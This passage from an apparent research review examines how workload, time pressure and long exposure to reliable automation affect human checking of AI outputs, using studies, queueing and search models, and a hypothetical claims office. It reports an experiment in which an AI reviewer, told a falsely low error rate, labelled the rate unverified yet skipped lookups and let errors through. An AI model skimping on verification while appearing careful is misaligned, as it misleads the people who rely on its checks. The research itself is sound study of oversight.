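A heavy workload can also lead to errors that add to the workload. *Ironies of Generative AI* (Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2024) describes pilots who failed to check their systems sufficiently when they were busy, and operators in a spacecraft simulator who complied with recommendations without properly assessing them. The paper points out that recovering from the resulting errors takes more work, which leaves even less attention for checking.

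### Less time for each item

When reviewers have a longer queue but no other tasks, they have to check each item faster. In *The Effect of Faster Reporting Speed for Imaging Studies on the Number of Misses and Interpretation Errors*, Sokolovskaya and colleagues (2015) had five radiologists read CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal speed and at about twice that speed. The share of scans with a major miss rose from 10 percent at normal speed to about 27 percent at the faster speed. This was a small pilot study without any automation, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

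The mammogram readers in the English screening trial also sped up as they worked through a batch, without finding fewer cancers. But they set their own pace and could slow down for a difficult image. Someone working to an imposed pace can only do that by taking time from another case.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) measured time and errors when people had an AI system to help them. Volunteers prescribed medicines to imaginary sick aliens using a set of logical rules. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60 percent of the time, a second-best one 20 percent of the time and a wrong one 20 percent of the time. In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Some had a clock counting down the session and a second timer with a recommended limit of 60 seconds per puzzle.

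| What people saw | Seconds per puzzle | Accuracy | Agreement with poor advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 86, then 44 with clocks | 66%, then 51% | |
| Advice before answering | 76, then 41 with clocks | 77%, then 74% | 41%, then 59% |
| Advice after a first answer | 79, then 55 with clocks | 79%, then 76% | 36%, then 44% |

The accuracy score gives half a point for choosing the second-best medicine, and "poor advice" means a recommendation of either the second-best medicine or a wrong one. When advice came first, the clocks cut the time per puzzle almost in half, and people agreed with poor advice significantly more often. Their overall accuracy still fell by only 3 points, compared with 15 for people who had no advice.

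In the claims office, this would be even harder to see. Only 2 percent of decisions are wrong, so if the reviewer's agreement with wrong decisions rose from 41 to 59 percent, her share of correct verdicts would fall by less than half a percentage point, which fewer false alarms could easily hide.

Time pressure affects agreement with poor advice less consistently than the main result suggests. In an earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 159 people alternated between 5-minute blocks with and without a clock. When advice came first, time pressure raised agreement with poor advice only from 51 to 56 percent, which was not a significant change. One reason may be that people who had worked against the clock kept working quickly after it was removed. If reviewers do the same, a week of backlog could shorten their checks even after the queue has cleared, though a 20-minute game is weak evidence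 for this. In the main experiment, people who got a random mixture of the three arrangements agreed with poor advice slightly less often under time pressure.

Asking people to answer before they see the advice may help those who rely on it most. In an exploratory analysis of hard puzzles under time pressure, these people scored 70 percent when they answered first and 55 percent when they saw the advice first. But the time limits allowed people who always answered first to take about a third longer per puzzle than those who always saw the advice first. A reviewer with a growing queue would have to find that extra time.

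Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. They did this first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a 10-second countdown. The experts moved 48 percent of the way from their earlier estimate to the AI's without the countdown and 54 percent with it, a modest but statistically significant increase.

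The countdown did not increase how often a wrong AI estimate led an expert to abandon a correct judgement. This happened in 19 of 280 assessments, or about 7 percent, both with and without the countdown. That percentage understates the influence of wrong estimates, because the 280 include cases where the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start. In the cases where experts abandoned a correct judgement, their average error was 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. With only 19 cases on each side, this difference is suggestive at best. Rosbach and colleagues also acknowledge that pressure in a real laboratory usually comes from the number of cases, which a countdown may not imitate well.

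Earlier experiments are also inconsistent. Rosbach and colleagues cite one in which people relied more on automation under time pressure and another in which they relied on it less. Swaroop and colleagues describe a study in which people answered alone and then saw the AI's recommendation. Giving them less time for that second look usually made them rely on the AI less. One explanation that fits several of these results is that hurried people tend to keep the answer they already have. If so, time pressure is more dangerous for the claims reviewer than for someone who judges a case before seeing the machine's decision, because every file she receives already contains that decision.

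### What people leave out

People who have less time for each output often switch to a different kind of check. Simkute and colleagues describe stock traders who moved from making trades to monitoring automated ones. They couldn't follow individual trades in real time, so they watched summaries, and missed more trades while they worked out what the summaries meant. Programmers who received many AI suggestions at once scanned them for familiar keywords and structures. A claims reviewer might similarly confirm that every box on the form has an entry without checking whether the entries make sense together.

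People also choose where to save effort. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users of AI agents said they adjusted their oversight to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. When time was short, they put finishing the task ahead of understanding how the AI had produced the output. They sometimes reduced their oversight deliberately, but could also do so without noticing at the time. This is a reason to distrust reviewers' own estimates of how carefully they check, including those in this study.

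In an extreme case, reviewers hardly check the outputs at all. In 2023, the US investigative news organisation ProPublica reported on the health insurer Cigna in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. A computer system flagged claims in which the treatment did not match an approved diagnosis, and company doctors signed off the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

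Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the process sped up payment for routine procedures and that, because the review took place after treatment, nobody was denied care. In that reply, Cigna didn't dispute that the doctors spent very little time on each claim. But the case is weak evidence about workload, because batch approval was built into the process and there is no sign that the doctors used to read each file and stopped when the queue grew. The average time per claim also doesn't show how many denials were wrong.

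### When the queue doubles

The effect of a growing queue is easier to see at software companies, because their systems record who looked at what. A programmer proposes a change to a program by submitting a pull request, which colleagues can comment on, approve or reject. Merging the pull request makes the change part of the program. AI tools now write many pull requests, but people still have to review them.

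*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers a software company that set out in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The study uses records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, each active developer was submitting 44 a month, up from 21 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as AI-authored. Total volume had grown by a factor of 3.1 but the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so the load on each reviewer had doubled.

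As the number of pull requests grew substantially, the share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent, and the share approved without comment stayed at about half.

The median reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month before and after the increase in volume, while silent approvals roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of time or energy for careful reviews and to have approved the extra pull requests without one. Some silent approvals may follow a careful reading, but that is unlikely to explain the whole increase in them.

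One result seems to conflict with this. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size, those labelled as AI-authored received about 9 percent more human comments after June 2025. They also took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to a merge. But that time includes hours when the pull request waited while the reviewer did something else, so it can rise even when the time spent checking falls.

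Evidence from public software projects is also mixed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five AI agents drew more comments on average than human ones but merged faster. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the median project merged almost no pull requests without review, whether they came from humans or agents. Among the projects that did merge some without review, the rate for agents' work was 69 percent for changes to tests but 25 percent for bug fixes. This suggests that those projects skipped reviews where they thought a mistake would matter less.

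*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at public AI research and development projects. Humans reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people accounted for it. The review rate for work by a group the study calls "fleet operators" fell below 30 percent, but it was already lower than most in early 2024, at about 50 percent, before the study could detect any AI use.

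The same study found fewer human comments per thousand lines of code, which it presents as a sign of reduced attention. Longer AI-written changes could also lower this rate, even if reviewers spent as long as before on each pull request. None of these figures from public projects measures each reviewer's workload, so they are weaker evidence about the effects of workload than the company's records.

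### What revert rates can show

He et al. found little sign that reviewers at the company were letting more bad code through, as one might expect if they were checking less. The share of pull requests that developers merged gradually fell from 91 to 85 percent, which one would not expect if reviewers had started approving everything. The share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Authors were also no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next week or two.

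The lack of a jump in reverts is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. Reverts should have jumped if human reviewers had been catching many changes that would have immediately broken the product, and had then stopped catching them. But a revert happens only after someone notices a problem, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of repairing it. Slow damage, such as code that nobody can maintain, may never lead to a revert.

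In the claims office, the rough equivalent is a decision reopened on appeal. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 decisions are wrong, the reviewer catches 15, and one in five of the errors she misses leads to a successful appeal. The office then reopens one decision. If she catches only 10 because the queue is longer, the office reopens two. Her misses have doubled, but the manager sees the share of reopened decisions rise from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, which could easily be chance.

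Now suppose the system improves at the same time and makes only 10 errors. She catches half of them, five get through, and the office reopens one decision, as before. The reopening rate is unchanged even though she now catches half of the errors instead of three-quarters. The software company was in a similar position. The tools that wrote the code, the automated reviewers and the human reviewing all changed together, so a flat revert rate can't show the effect of each change.

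He and colleagues recognise most of these limits. They say that reverts miss defects, incidents and problems with maintenance, that growing volume dilutes the share of reverts, and that the AI label may favour safer changes. Human review may also never have caught many serious defects, in which case reducing it would do little harm. To distinguish that from the other explanations, the company would need to know how many errors were in the pull requests before anyone reviewed them.

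### Limits on items per shift

None of the studies above tested a cap on the number of items one person checks in a day, which is the obvious response to a growing queue. Most could not have tested one, because they did not measure both checking time and missed errors. Swaroop and colleagues measured both, as did Sokolovskaya and colleagues, but in short experiments with an imposed pace. The flight simulations counted missed failures and timed people's responses, but not how long they spent checking. Rosbach and colleagues measured errors and how much the AI's advice influenced people under a fixed countdown. ProPublica had times but no count of errors, and He and colleagues had elapsed times and reverts.

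Some fields cap workload. US federal rules for medical laboratories allow one person to screen at most 100 slides of cells, such as cervical smears, in 24 hours, and those 100 must take at least 8 hours. That averages at least 4.8 minutes per slide, close to what the claims reviewer has with her shorter queue. The laboratory must also set a personal limit for each screener based on performance and reassess it every six months. These rules are a precedent for capping AI review, but a legal maximum for slides doesn't show how many insurance claims or pull requests a person can check well.

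An office could run its own test by randomly assigning reviewers to 120 or 240 files a shift and comparing their hit rates. The test would be long because errors are rare. To distinguish a hit rate of 75 percent from one of 60 percent with reasonable confidence, the office would need about 150 errors under each quota. If 2 percent of decisions are wrong, that means 7,500 files per quota, or more than 60 shifts at the lower quota. Someone would also have to establish independently which decisions were wrong. Placing known errors in the queue would make the test much shorter.

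A cap also leaves some files unchecked. He and colleagues recommend that companies plan for this by setting targets for the coverage and depth of review, deciding in advance which changes can go through without human review, and keeping track of the code that people no longer read. Suppose that 240 claims arrive, the office caps the reviewer at 120 chosen at random, and she catches 75 percent of the errors in those. She finds 37.5 percent of all the errors. She would have found more by skimming all 240 if her hit rate stayed above 37.5 percent.

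## Is checking less under load a mistake or a sensible use of time?

With 240 claims and one reviewer, an office can have her skim every claim or read half of them properly. The better choice depends on how quickly the chance of finding an error rises as she keeps looking. The mathematician Bernard Koopman described the simplest case in a 1946 report on naval search. When someone looks steadily with no good idea of where the target is, the chance of still not having found it falls exponentially. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, applies this law to people who check drafts produced by AI:

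chance of finding an error within V minutes = 1 − exp(−V/κ)

Here V is the checking time and κ is the mean search time, which is 2 minutes in the claims office. If a decision is wrong, the reviewer has a 39 percent chance of finding the error within 1 minute, 63 percent within 2 and 86 percent within 4. Each extra minute adds less than the one before, because it helps only if she hasn't already found the error.

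Suppose she divides her 480-minute shift equally among the claims, 2 percent of which are wrong.

| Claims per shift | Minutes for each | Errors present | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 4 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| 240 | 2 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 480 | 1 | 9.6 | 3.8 | 5.8 |
| 960 | 0.5 | 19.2 | 4.2 | 15.0 |

She catches twice as many errors with 960 claims as with 120, but her misses rise from about one every three shifts to 15 per shift. A manager who counted only her corrections might think she had improved.

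She can't expect to catch more than 4.8 errors a shift, however many claims arrive. She spends only 2 percent of her 480 minutes, or 9.6 minutes, on claims that contain an error, and she needs an average of 2 minutes to find each error.

In the office with 240 claims, the checker catches 3.0 errors if she skims them all and 2.1 if she reads 120 and ignores the rest. But this assumes that she can start finding errors as soon as she opens a claim. If she first needs half a minute to understand what each claim is about, she catches about 2.0 errors when she checks 120 claims, 2.5 when she checks 240, 2.1 when she checks 480 and none when she checks 960. With 480 claims waiting, she would then catch more errors by checking only half of them.

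### When a check is worth the time

Dividing time equally makes little sense if some claims look riskier than others. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, let the reviewer choose how long to spend on each output. A quick look at a claim gives her an estimate, π, of the risk that the decision is wrong. For example, she may notice a missing calculation or a conflict with the source documents. An error that gets through costs K minutes, including the time to correct it and the harm it does in the meantime. A minute of checking costs θ, the price of attention. She chooses V to make this total as small as possible:

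θV + πK exp(−V/κ)

The left-hand term is the cost of her time, and the right-hand term is the expected cost of missing an error. Bartolucci and Vivo's formulas look slightly different because they use κ for the rate at which checking removes risk, which is the reciprocal of the mean search time.

After V minutes, the chance that the claim still contains an error she hasn't found is π exp(−V/κ). If she keeps looking, she finds such errors at a rate of 1/κ per minute, and each one she finds saves K minutes. She should therefore stop when (K/κ) × π exp(−V/κ) has fallen to θ. If it is no higher than θ before she starts, she shouldn't check the claim at all. Solving for V gives both a threshold and a checking time:

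do not check if π is at or below θκ/K

otherwise, check for κ ln(πK/(θκ)) minutes

Lijo reaches the same rule but fixes θ at 1 and subtracts the repair time from K, because each error found takes time to fix.

Suppose that a missed error wastes 200 minutes, repair time is negligible, and each minute of checking takes one minute from other work. The risk threshold for checking is then 2/200, or 1 percent. For a claim with a 2 percent risk, the best checking time is 2 × ln 2, or about 1.4 minutes, which gives her a 50 percent chance of finding an error if there is one. If each minute of checking instead takes the equivalent of two minutes from other work, the threshold rises to 2 percent and the best checking time for the same claim is zero.

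| Risk that the decision is wrong | Best check at θ = 1 | Best check at θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none |
| 2% | 1.4 minutes | none |
| 5% | 3.2 minutes | 1.8 minutes |
| 10% | 4.6 minutes | 3.2 minutes |
| 20% | 6.0 minutes | 4.6 minutes |

Above the threshold, each doubling of a claim's risk adds 1.4 minutes of checking. When she follows the rule, every claim she checks ends up with the same remaining risk, equal to the threshold, however risky it looked at first.

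### How a queue raises the price of attention

The reviewer can check up to 346 claims in a shift at 1.4 minutes each. At that rate, 480 claims would take 665 minutes, so spending more time on one claim leaves less for the others. She can check all 480 in her shift only if she acts as though her attention were worth about 1.2, which shortens the best check to 1 minute.

Bartolucci and Vivo calculate the price of attention from the delay that checking causes. If the average check takes a little longer, every claim behind it waits longer, and the price is this extra waiting multiplied by the cost of waiting. Under their formula, the price is inversely proportional to the square of the team's spare capacity. If a team goes from being busy 80 percent of the time to 90 percent, its spare capacity halves, and this alone quadruples the price of each minute of checking.

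Longer checks also add to the queue, so Bartolucci and Vivo look for a price at which the checks people choose create just enough congestion to produce that price. In their illustration, risky outputs become more common while the number of arrivals stays the same. The price rises from 0.43 to 1.32, and the threshold for checking rises from a risk of 11 percent to 33 percent. Reviewers therefore accept more of the moderately risky outputs without checking them, just when the queue contains more risky outputs.

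These figures come from parameters that Bartolucci and Vivo chose, not from observations of a workplace. The equations can also have more than one solution, so in principle the same team with the same work could have either a short queue and careful checks or a long queue and superficial ones. In such cases, Bartolucci and Vivo report the least congested solution.

Checking less can also lengthen the queue, because missed errors come back as work. Bartolucci and Vivo give an example in which a task takes an hour by hand. With AI, it takes half an hour to review, but 15 percent of outputs later come back and need more than two hours of repair on average. The average time per task still falls to 51 minutes. But if a task arrives every two hours on average, the average wait before someone starts on it rises from 33 to 42 minutes by their formula, because each long repair delays the tasks behind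 it. AI shortens the wait only once about three tasks arrive every four hours, when people working by hand would have little spare time.

Bartolucci and Vivo argue that their model could explain, without assuming any bias, why complacency gets worse under load. The model would also fit the finding in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that practice alone does not remove complacency, since practice doesn't shorten the queue. But a bias that people can't easily unlearn would produce the same result, so this finding doesn't favour either explanation.

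### Better systems and misplaced trust

Suppose the claims system's error rate falls from 8 percent to 4 percent and then to 2 percent. At a price of 1, the best checking time falls from 4.2 minutes to 2.8 and then to 1.4. The rate of missed errors stays at 1 percent, because the reviewer always stops when the remaining risk reaches the threshold. The improvement saves her time, but 10 wrong decisions in every 1,000 still reach claimants. Further improvements reduce the number of errors that get through only once the error rate falls below 1 percent and she stops checking altogether.

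This is the most surprising of Lijo's results, and nobody has yet tested it on people. The result depends on the reviewer using the improvement to save time. If the office kept her checks at 4 minutes, the same improvement would cut missed errors by three-quarters.

The result also requires her to know the error rate. Suppose that 2 percent of decisions are wrong but she thinks only 1 percent are. She stops checking because 1 percent is exactly the threshold. Over 100 claims, she saves 139 minutes but lets through one more error than she would with the best checks, which loses 200 minutes. She appears to work faster, but the net loss is 61 minutes. If she instead thinks 4 percent are wrong, she checks for too long and loses 39 minutes per 100 claims, after subtracting the value of the extra errors she catches.

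In general, someone who believes that a system makes m times fewer errors than it does loses κ(m − 1 − ln m) minutes per output, where κ is the mean search time, provided that she still checks a little. Overestimating a system's reliability by a factor of ten loses up to 6.7 times the mean search time per output, while underestimating it by the same factor loses only 1.4 times.

Lijo tested the effect of over-trust on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, instead of people. The reviewer checked short briefs about company accounts, each with nine figures it could look up. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. About 30 percent of the drafts contained a wrong figure. When told the true rate, the reviewer let no errors through. When told the rate was 3 percent, it looked up about seven fewer figures per draft, and 22.5 percent of the finished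 briefs contained an error.

With those prices, looking up every figure is worthwhile only if more than 4.5 percent of drafts are wrong. The AI reviewer's instructions gave a rate of 3 percent, so it had little reason to do a full check, and the fault lay mainly in that figure. A warning to treat the claimed rate as unverified didn't help, since most reviews called it unverified and then looked up nothing. The experiment also did not show the gradual increase that the formula predicts, because nearly every review looked up either all nine figures or none. It covered a single model with costs written into its instructions, and it provides no direct evidence about people.

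### What the results depend on

Lijo assumes that each output contains at most one error that matters, that every correction is right, and that the reviewer decides in advance how long to check instead of stopping when she finds something. The model also has no false alarms. In the claims office, false alarms take up time and delay correct payments, so a realistic rule would have to account for them.

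The exponential law is a strong assumption. It means that if there is an error the reviewer hasn't found, her chance of finding it in the next minute is the same however long she has already searched. In practice, she would probably start where errors are common, and she might get tired. When Lijo tried other laws, the logarithmic rule no longer held and the rate of missed errors was no longer constant. Over-trust still didn't make the reviewer slower or more accurate in any of 12 comparisons.

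Bartolucci and Vivo also consider errors that no amount of checking would reveal, such as well-forged invoices. If a quarter of errors are like this, checking is worth only three-quarters as much, and the best checking time for a 2 percent risk falls from 1.4 to 0.8 minutes. The arithmetic is correct but could mislead an office, which might do better to obtain information that exposes those errors.

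A fixed threshold is also risky if people can learn it. A dishonest claimant who knew that the office never checked small, routine-looking claims could submit false ones of that kind. Bartolucci and Vivo suggest adding some random checks when people may be trying to get errors past the reviewer.

### The dispute over complacency

In the 1960s, John Senders studied how much checking is enough by examining how often people need to look at a moving dial. *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) describes his theory and experiments. To follow a signal whose fastest part repeats W times a second, an observer has to sample it at least 2W times a second, so a fast-moving dial needs more looks than a slow one.

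In Senders's first experiment, five students watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days. They looked at the faster dials more often, and the relationship was almost linear, with a slope of 2.44, fairly close to the 2 that the theory requires. In later experiments with six dials, the slope was only 0.61. People looked at the slowest dial about three times as often as the theory required and at the fastest about half as often.

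Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 students and modern eye-tracking equipment, and got similar results. They also found that people looked at the dials at irregular intervals. Whether someone looked at a dial depended on the angle and speed of its pointer at the time, so people were using what they saw to decide where to look next.

Senders's theory treats all dials as equally important. Carbonell's model adds the harm from missing something. Looking at one instrument delays looking at the others, so the observer should turn to the instrument with the highest risk, meaning the chance that its pointer has crossed a limit multiplied by the harm from not noticing. Bartolucci and Vivo apply the same reasoning to a queue of work with their "price of attention".

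In "Attention and Complacency" (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that a missed failure doesn't prove someone was complacent, because the person may have been looking somewhere more important at the time. If people should look rarely at things that rarely go wrong, even an ideal observer will sometimes miss a failure. Studies that only counted missed failures, such as the flight-simulation experiments of 1993, could not show complacency because they had no standard for how often people should have looked.

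*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tries to provide such a standard for a flight simulation by assigning a penalty to each way of dividing attention. Applied to data from earlier experiments, the model gave higher penalties to the monitoring of people with constantly reliable automation, which suggests that they were making a mistake. But in that model the best way to monitor is the same however reliable the automation is, whereas in Lijo's model a more reliable system should get shorter checks. Whether someone counts as complacent can therefore depend on which model is used as the standard.

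Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) answered the objection by comparing the checks people made with the checks they needed to make. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) summarises that study and uses a similar task. Participants supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something went wrong, an automated aid raised an alarm and gave a diagnosis, which participants could verify by clicking to reveal the relevant readings. In the 2012 version, most diagnoses took two to four readings to verify, so the researchers could see who had opened enough of them.

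In the 2008 study, 21 percent of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. They had generally been accepting the aid's diagnoses without checking them adequately. Only a minority of those who opened all the necessary readings made the same mistake. This is good evidence that most of the errors came from incomplete checking rather than from weighing the readings badly.

It partly answers Moray and Inagaki. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had a standard for how much checking people needed to do to be sure of a diagnosis, but not for how much was worth the time. The claims reviewer who stops after 1.4 minutes has not verified the decision, so she would count as complacent by their standard, even though she is doing exactly what she should by Bartolucci and Vivo's. An office that wants full verification has to give her enough time for it.

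Some errors are hard to justify by either standard. In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues found signs that people sometimes looked at a reading that contradicted the automated aid and either discounted it or failed to take it in. These people had already spent time on the check, so saving time can't explain why they missed the aid's error.

### When someone else pays for the error

A reviewer who follows the rule might still check too little, because she may not count all the time a missed error takes up. Suppose the claimant spends half of the 200 minutes telephoning the office, gathering documents and appealing. If the reviewer counts only the office's 100 minutes, her threshold rises to 2 percent and she stops checking typical claims. The threshold would rise by the same amount if a queue made her attention twice as valuable, but here it rises without a queue.

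Bartolucci and Vivo point out that an organisation can make the same mistake in its accounts. If the cost of errors falls on customers, another department or a later reporting period, the automated process looks cheaper than it is. In the claims office, an overpayment costs the insurer money, while a wrongful refusal costs the claimant and may never come back to the office. A reviewer who considered only the insurer's costs would check payments carefully and approve refusals with little checking, which would be a sensible use of time for the insurer but not for its customers.

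No experiment seems to have varied who suffers the consequences of missed errors while keeping the work the same. It is therefore unclear how far professional pride or concern for claimants makes up for reviewers not suffering those consequences themselves.

An experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026), reanalysed by Lijo, provides some indirect evidence. It gave consultants a business task that OpenAI's GPT-4 handled badly. Without AI, they took an average of 37.7 minutes and 84.5 percent got the right answer. With GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it, they took 26.2 minutes and 60 percent got it right. By Lijo's calculation, the AI was worth using on this task only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes of a consultant's time.

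The consultants may have trusted GPT-4 too much, or they may have realised that a wrong answer in an experiment would do little harm and sensibly saved their effort. Lijo notes that the published data fit both explanations, and that researchers could distinguish between them by changing the stakes or telling participants how often the AI was wrong. The same doubt applies to many laboratory studies of over-reliance, because participants who miss an error rarely face the consequences.

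### When the reviewer never learns of her misses

Suppose she correctly estimates at first that 2 percent of claims contain errors, and she checks each claim for the optimal 1.4 minutes. She catches half the errors, so she finds one in 1 percent of claims. If she takes this as the true error rate, her estimate falls to the threshold at which she stops checking. She then finds no errors, which seems to confirm that she was right to stop. Each decision makes sense given what she believes, but every error now gets through.

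She could avoid this by allowing for the errors she misses, but she would need to know how good her checks are. Lijo calculates how much evidence would justify not checking. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of decisions are wrong, an office would have to audit about 300 random claims thoroughly and find no errors. Skimming a long run of claims without finding an error would not justify the same confidence.

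Experiencing a failure can make people check more, though apparently only for that kind of failure. In Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey's *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, 24 participants trained with a diagnostic aid. Some saw the aid miss faults, and the others were only told that it might fail. Those who had seen the misses became less complacent about the aid's alarms and overlooked fewer faults. But they were no less complacent about its diagnoses, and followed wrong ones just as often. Manzey and colleagues report that 75 percent of participants in this study followed a wrong diagnosis.

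This doesn't necessarily count against the rational account, because a missed alarm is evidence that the alarms are unreliable but little evidence about the diagnoses. It suggests that a warning that the system is imperfect will affect the claims reviewer's checking less than seeing the particular kinds of error the system makes. But the experiment had only 24 people, so it could easily have missed a modest effect on how they treated the diagnoses.

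### Making checks cheaper

If a reviewer checks too little because checking takes too long, an office can try to reduce the mean search time. In the claims example, halving it from 2 minutes to 1 lowers the threshold from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The best check for a 2 percent risk still lasts 1.4 minutes, but the reviewer now catches three-quarters of the errors instead of half, which halves the rate of missed errors. A more accurate claims system would save her time but leave that rate unchanged.

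Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) provided early evidence for this approach in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They found that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what is at stake. They argue that an explanation reduces over-reliance when it makes a wrong answer easier to spot, but does little if understanding it takes as much work as doing the task.

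Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of help with checking. They asked 162 members of the public to judge answers that an AI system had extracted from news articles about endangered animals. Each person judged 15 answers, such as where a study took place or what it found, and on average 30 percent were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs whose words best matched the answer, and the third saw an explanation from a language model that the researchers had told to justify the answer.

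| What people saw | Seconds per answer | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 71.5% | about 74% | about 9% |
| Three passages | 33 | 64.7% | about 81% | about 16% |
| AI explanation | 25 | 86.5% | about 40% | about 2% |

The last two columns are calculated from the accuracy and acceptance rates that Irons and colleagues report, assuming that exactly 30 percent of the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy was 86 percent with the article, 83 percent with the passages and 81 percent with the AI explanation, and these differences were not statistically significant. The AI explanations were the fastest to use, but people who saw them missed about 60 percent of the wrong answers. An office that compared only overall accuracy and speed might choose the explanations without noticing this.

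The average rates imply that d′, the signal detection measure of how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, was between 1.8 and 2.0 in all three groups. People with AI explanations did only slightly worse on this measure, but they needed much more evidence before calling an answer wrong. The explanations also made them trust the original answers more, at 5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 for people given the full article and 4.3 for those given the passages.

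People with AI explanations spent about 8 seconds less per answer than people with passages, but missed 12 more wrong answers for every 100 answers they judged. Leaving needless rejections aside, the explanations are worth using only if a missed error does less harm than losing about a minute. Needless rejections also matter, though, and the passages produced more of them. At the same rates, the claims office would catch 8 more errors with passages in 1,000 claims containing 20 errors, but would also raise about 137 more false alarms. The true numbers would probably differ, because people object less readily when errors are rare.

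The experiment also put AI explanations at a disadvantage. Participants were told that the explanation was another AI's check on whether the answer was correct, but the model had been instructed to defend the answer. Sometimes it explained why the answer was wrong instead. An explanation that gave the evidence for and against might do less harm. The passages had limits too. When an answer drew on several parts of the article, people with the full text did significantly better than those with AI explanations. They also did somewhat better than those with passages, but that difference could be due to chance.

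Irons and colleagues excluded articles for which people had not opened enough of the supporting material, and replaced participants who repeatedly opened too little. Their results therefore show how well people judge an answer once they have looked at the evidence, but not whether a busy reviewer would look more often if the evidence were quicker to read.

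## How does long use of a reliable system change how people check it?

The claims reviewer sees 120 claims a shift, or more than 25,000 decisions a year, and about 98 percent of them are right. After a year, she may be checking less because she has come to trust the system. She may also have become worse at checking, because the system now does the work that once taught her what a wrong decision looks like. Both changes lead to missed errors, but she would need different help for each.

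The earliest evidence comes from single sessions. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) had people monitor an automated system that failed only once in half an hour. Fewer people noticed the failure when it came late in the session than when it came early. But an experiment this short can't show whether people missed the failure because they had come to rely on the automation or because they had stopped paying attention, since both become more likely as time passes.

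### Before and after a first failure

Manzey and colleagues recorded which readings people opened before accepting a diagnosis. In their first experiment, 42 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for two hours with an automated aid, which diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Over that time, the students opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential for verifying a diagnosis, while still opening about 93.5 percent of the essential ones. Up to this point, they seemed to be learning to check efficiently, although they skipped more of the essential readings when a fault was complicated to verify.

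Even so, 18 of the 42 followed the wrong diagnosis. Only one of 14 students who worked without the aid got the same fault wrong. Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed. Students who caught the aid's error spent longer on each reading than before, while those who missed it kept their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues think that many of these students still went through the routine of checking but no longer took in what they saw. An office that logs only which pages its reviewers open could not distinguish such students from careful reviewers.

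The second experiment, with 88 students, tested the effect of an earlier failure. Half the students saw a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. All the students saw one at the end, after either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row.

| Earlier experience in the session | Followed the final wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones | After 20 correct ones |
|---|---|---|
| No failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
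| One failure at the start | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

In the longer sessions, students who had seen an early failure opened 97.4 percent of the essential readings, compared with 92.0 percent among the others, and this difference lasted for the full two hours. Their trust in the aid fell sharply after the failure but recovered over about 20 correct diagnoses, and they still checked it thoroughly after that. Surveys of reviewers' trust in a system may therefore be a poor guide to how they check it.

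Manzey and colleagues found that people were no more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones (5 of 44 people) than after 5 (6 of 44), although they had expected the longer run to increase the likelihood. One possible reason is that reliance had already formed in training, when the aid was always right. Another is that the two-hour session was too short. They acknowledge that these effects usually develop over months or years, which laboratory studies have to compress into a session.

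In the claims office, the system gets one claim in 50 wrong on average, and the reviewer misses some of these errors. If her trust recovers as fast as the students' did, it will usually return before she finds another error. Nobody can tell from a two-hour session whether she would keep checking carefully for that long.

### Why better systems get less effort

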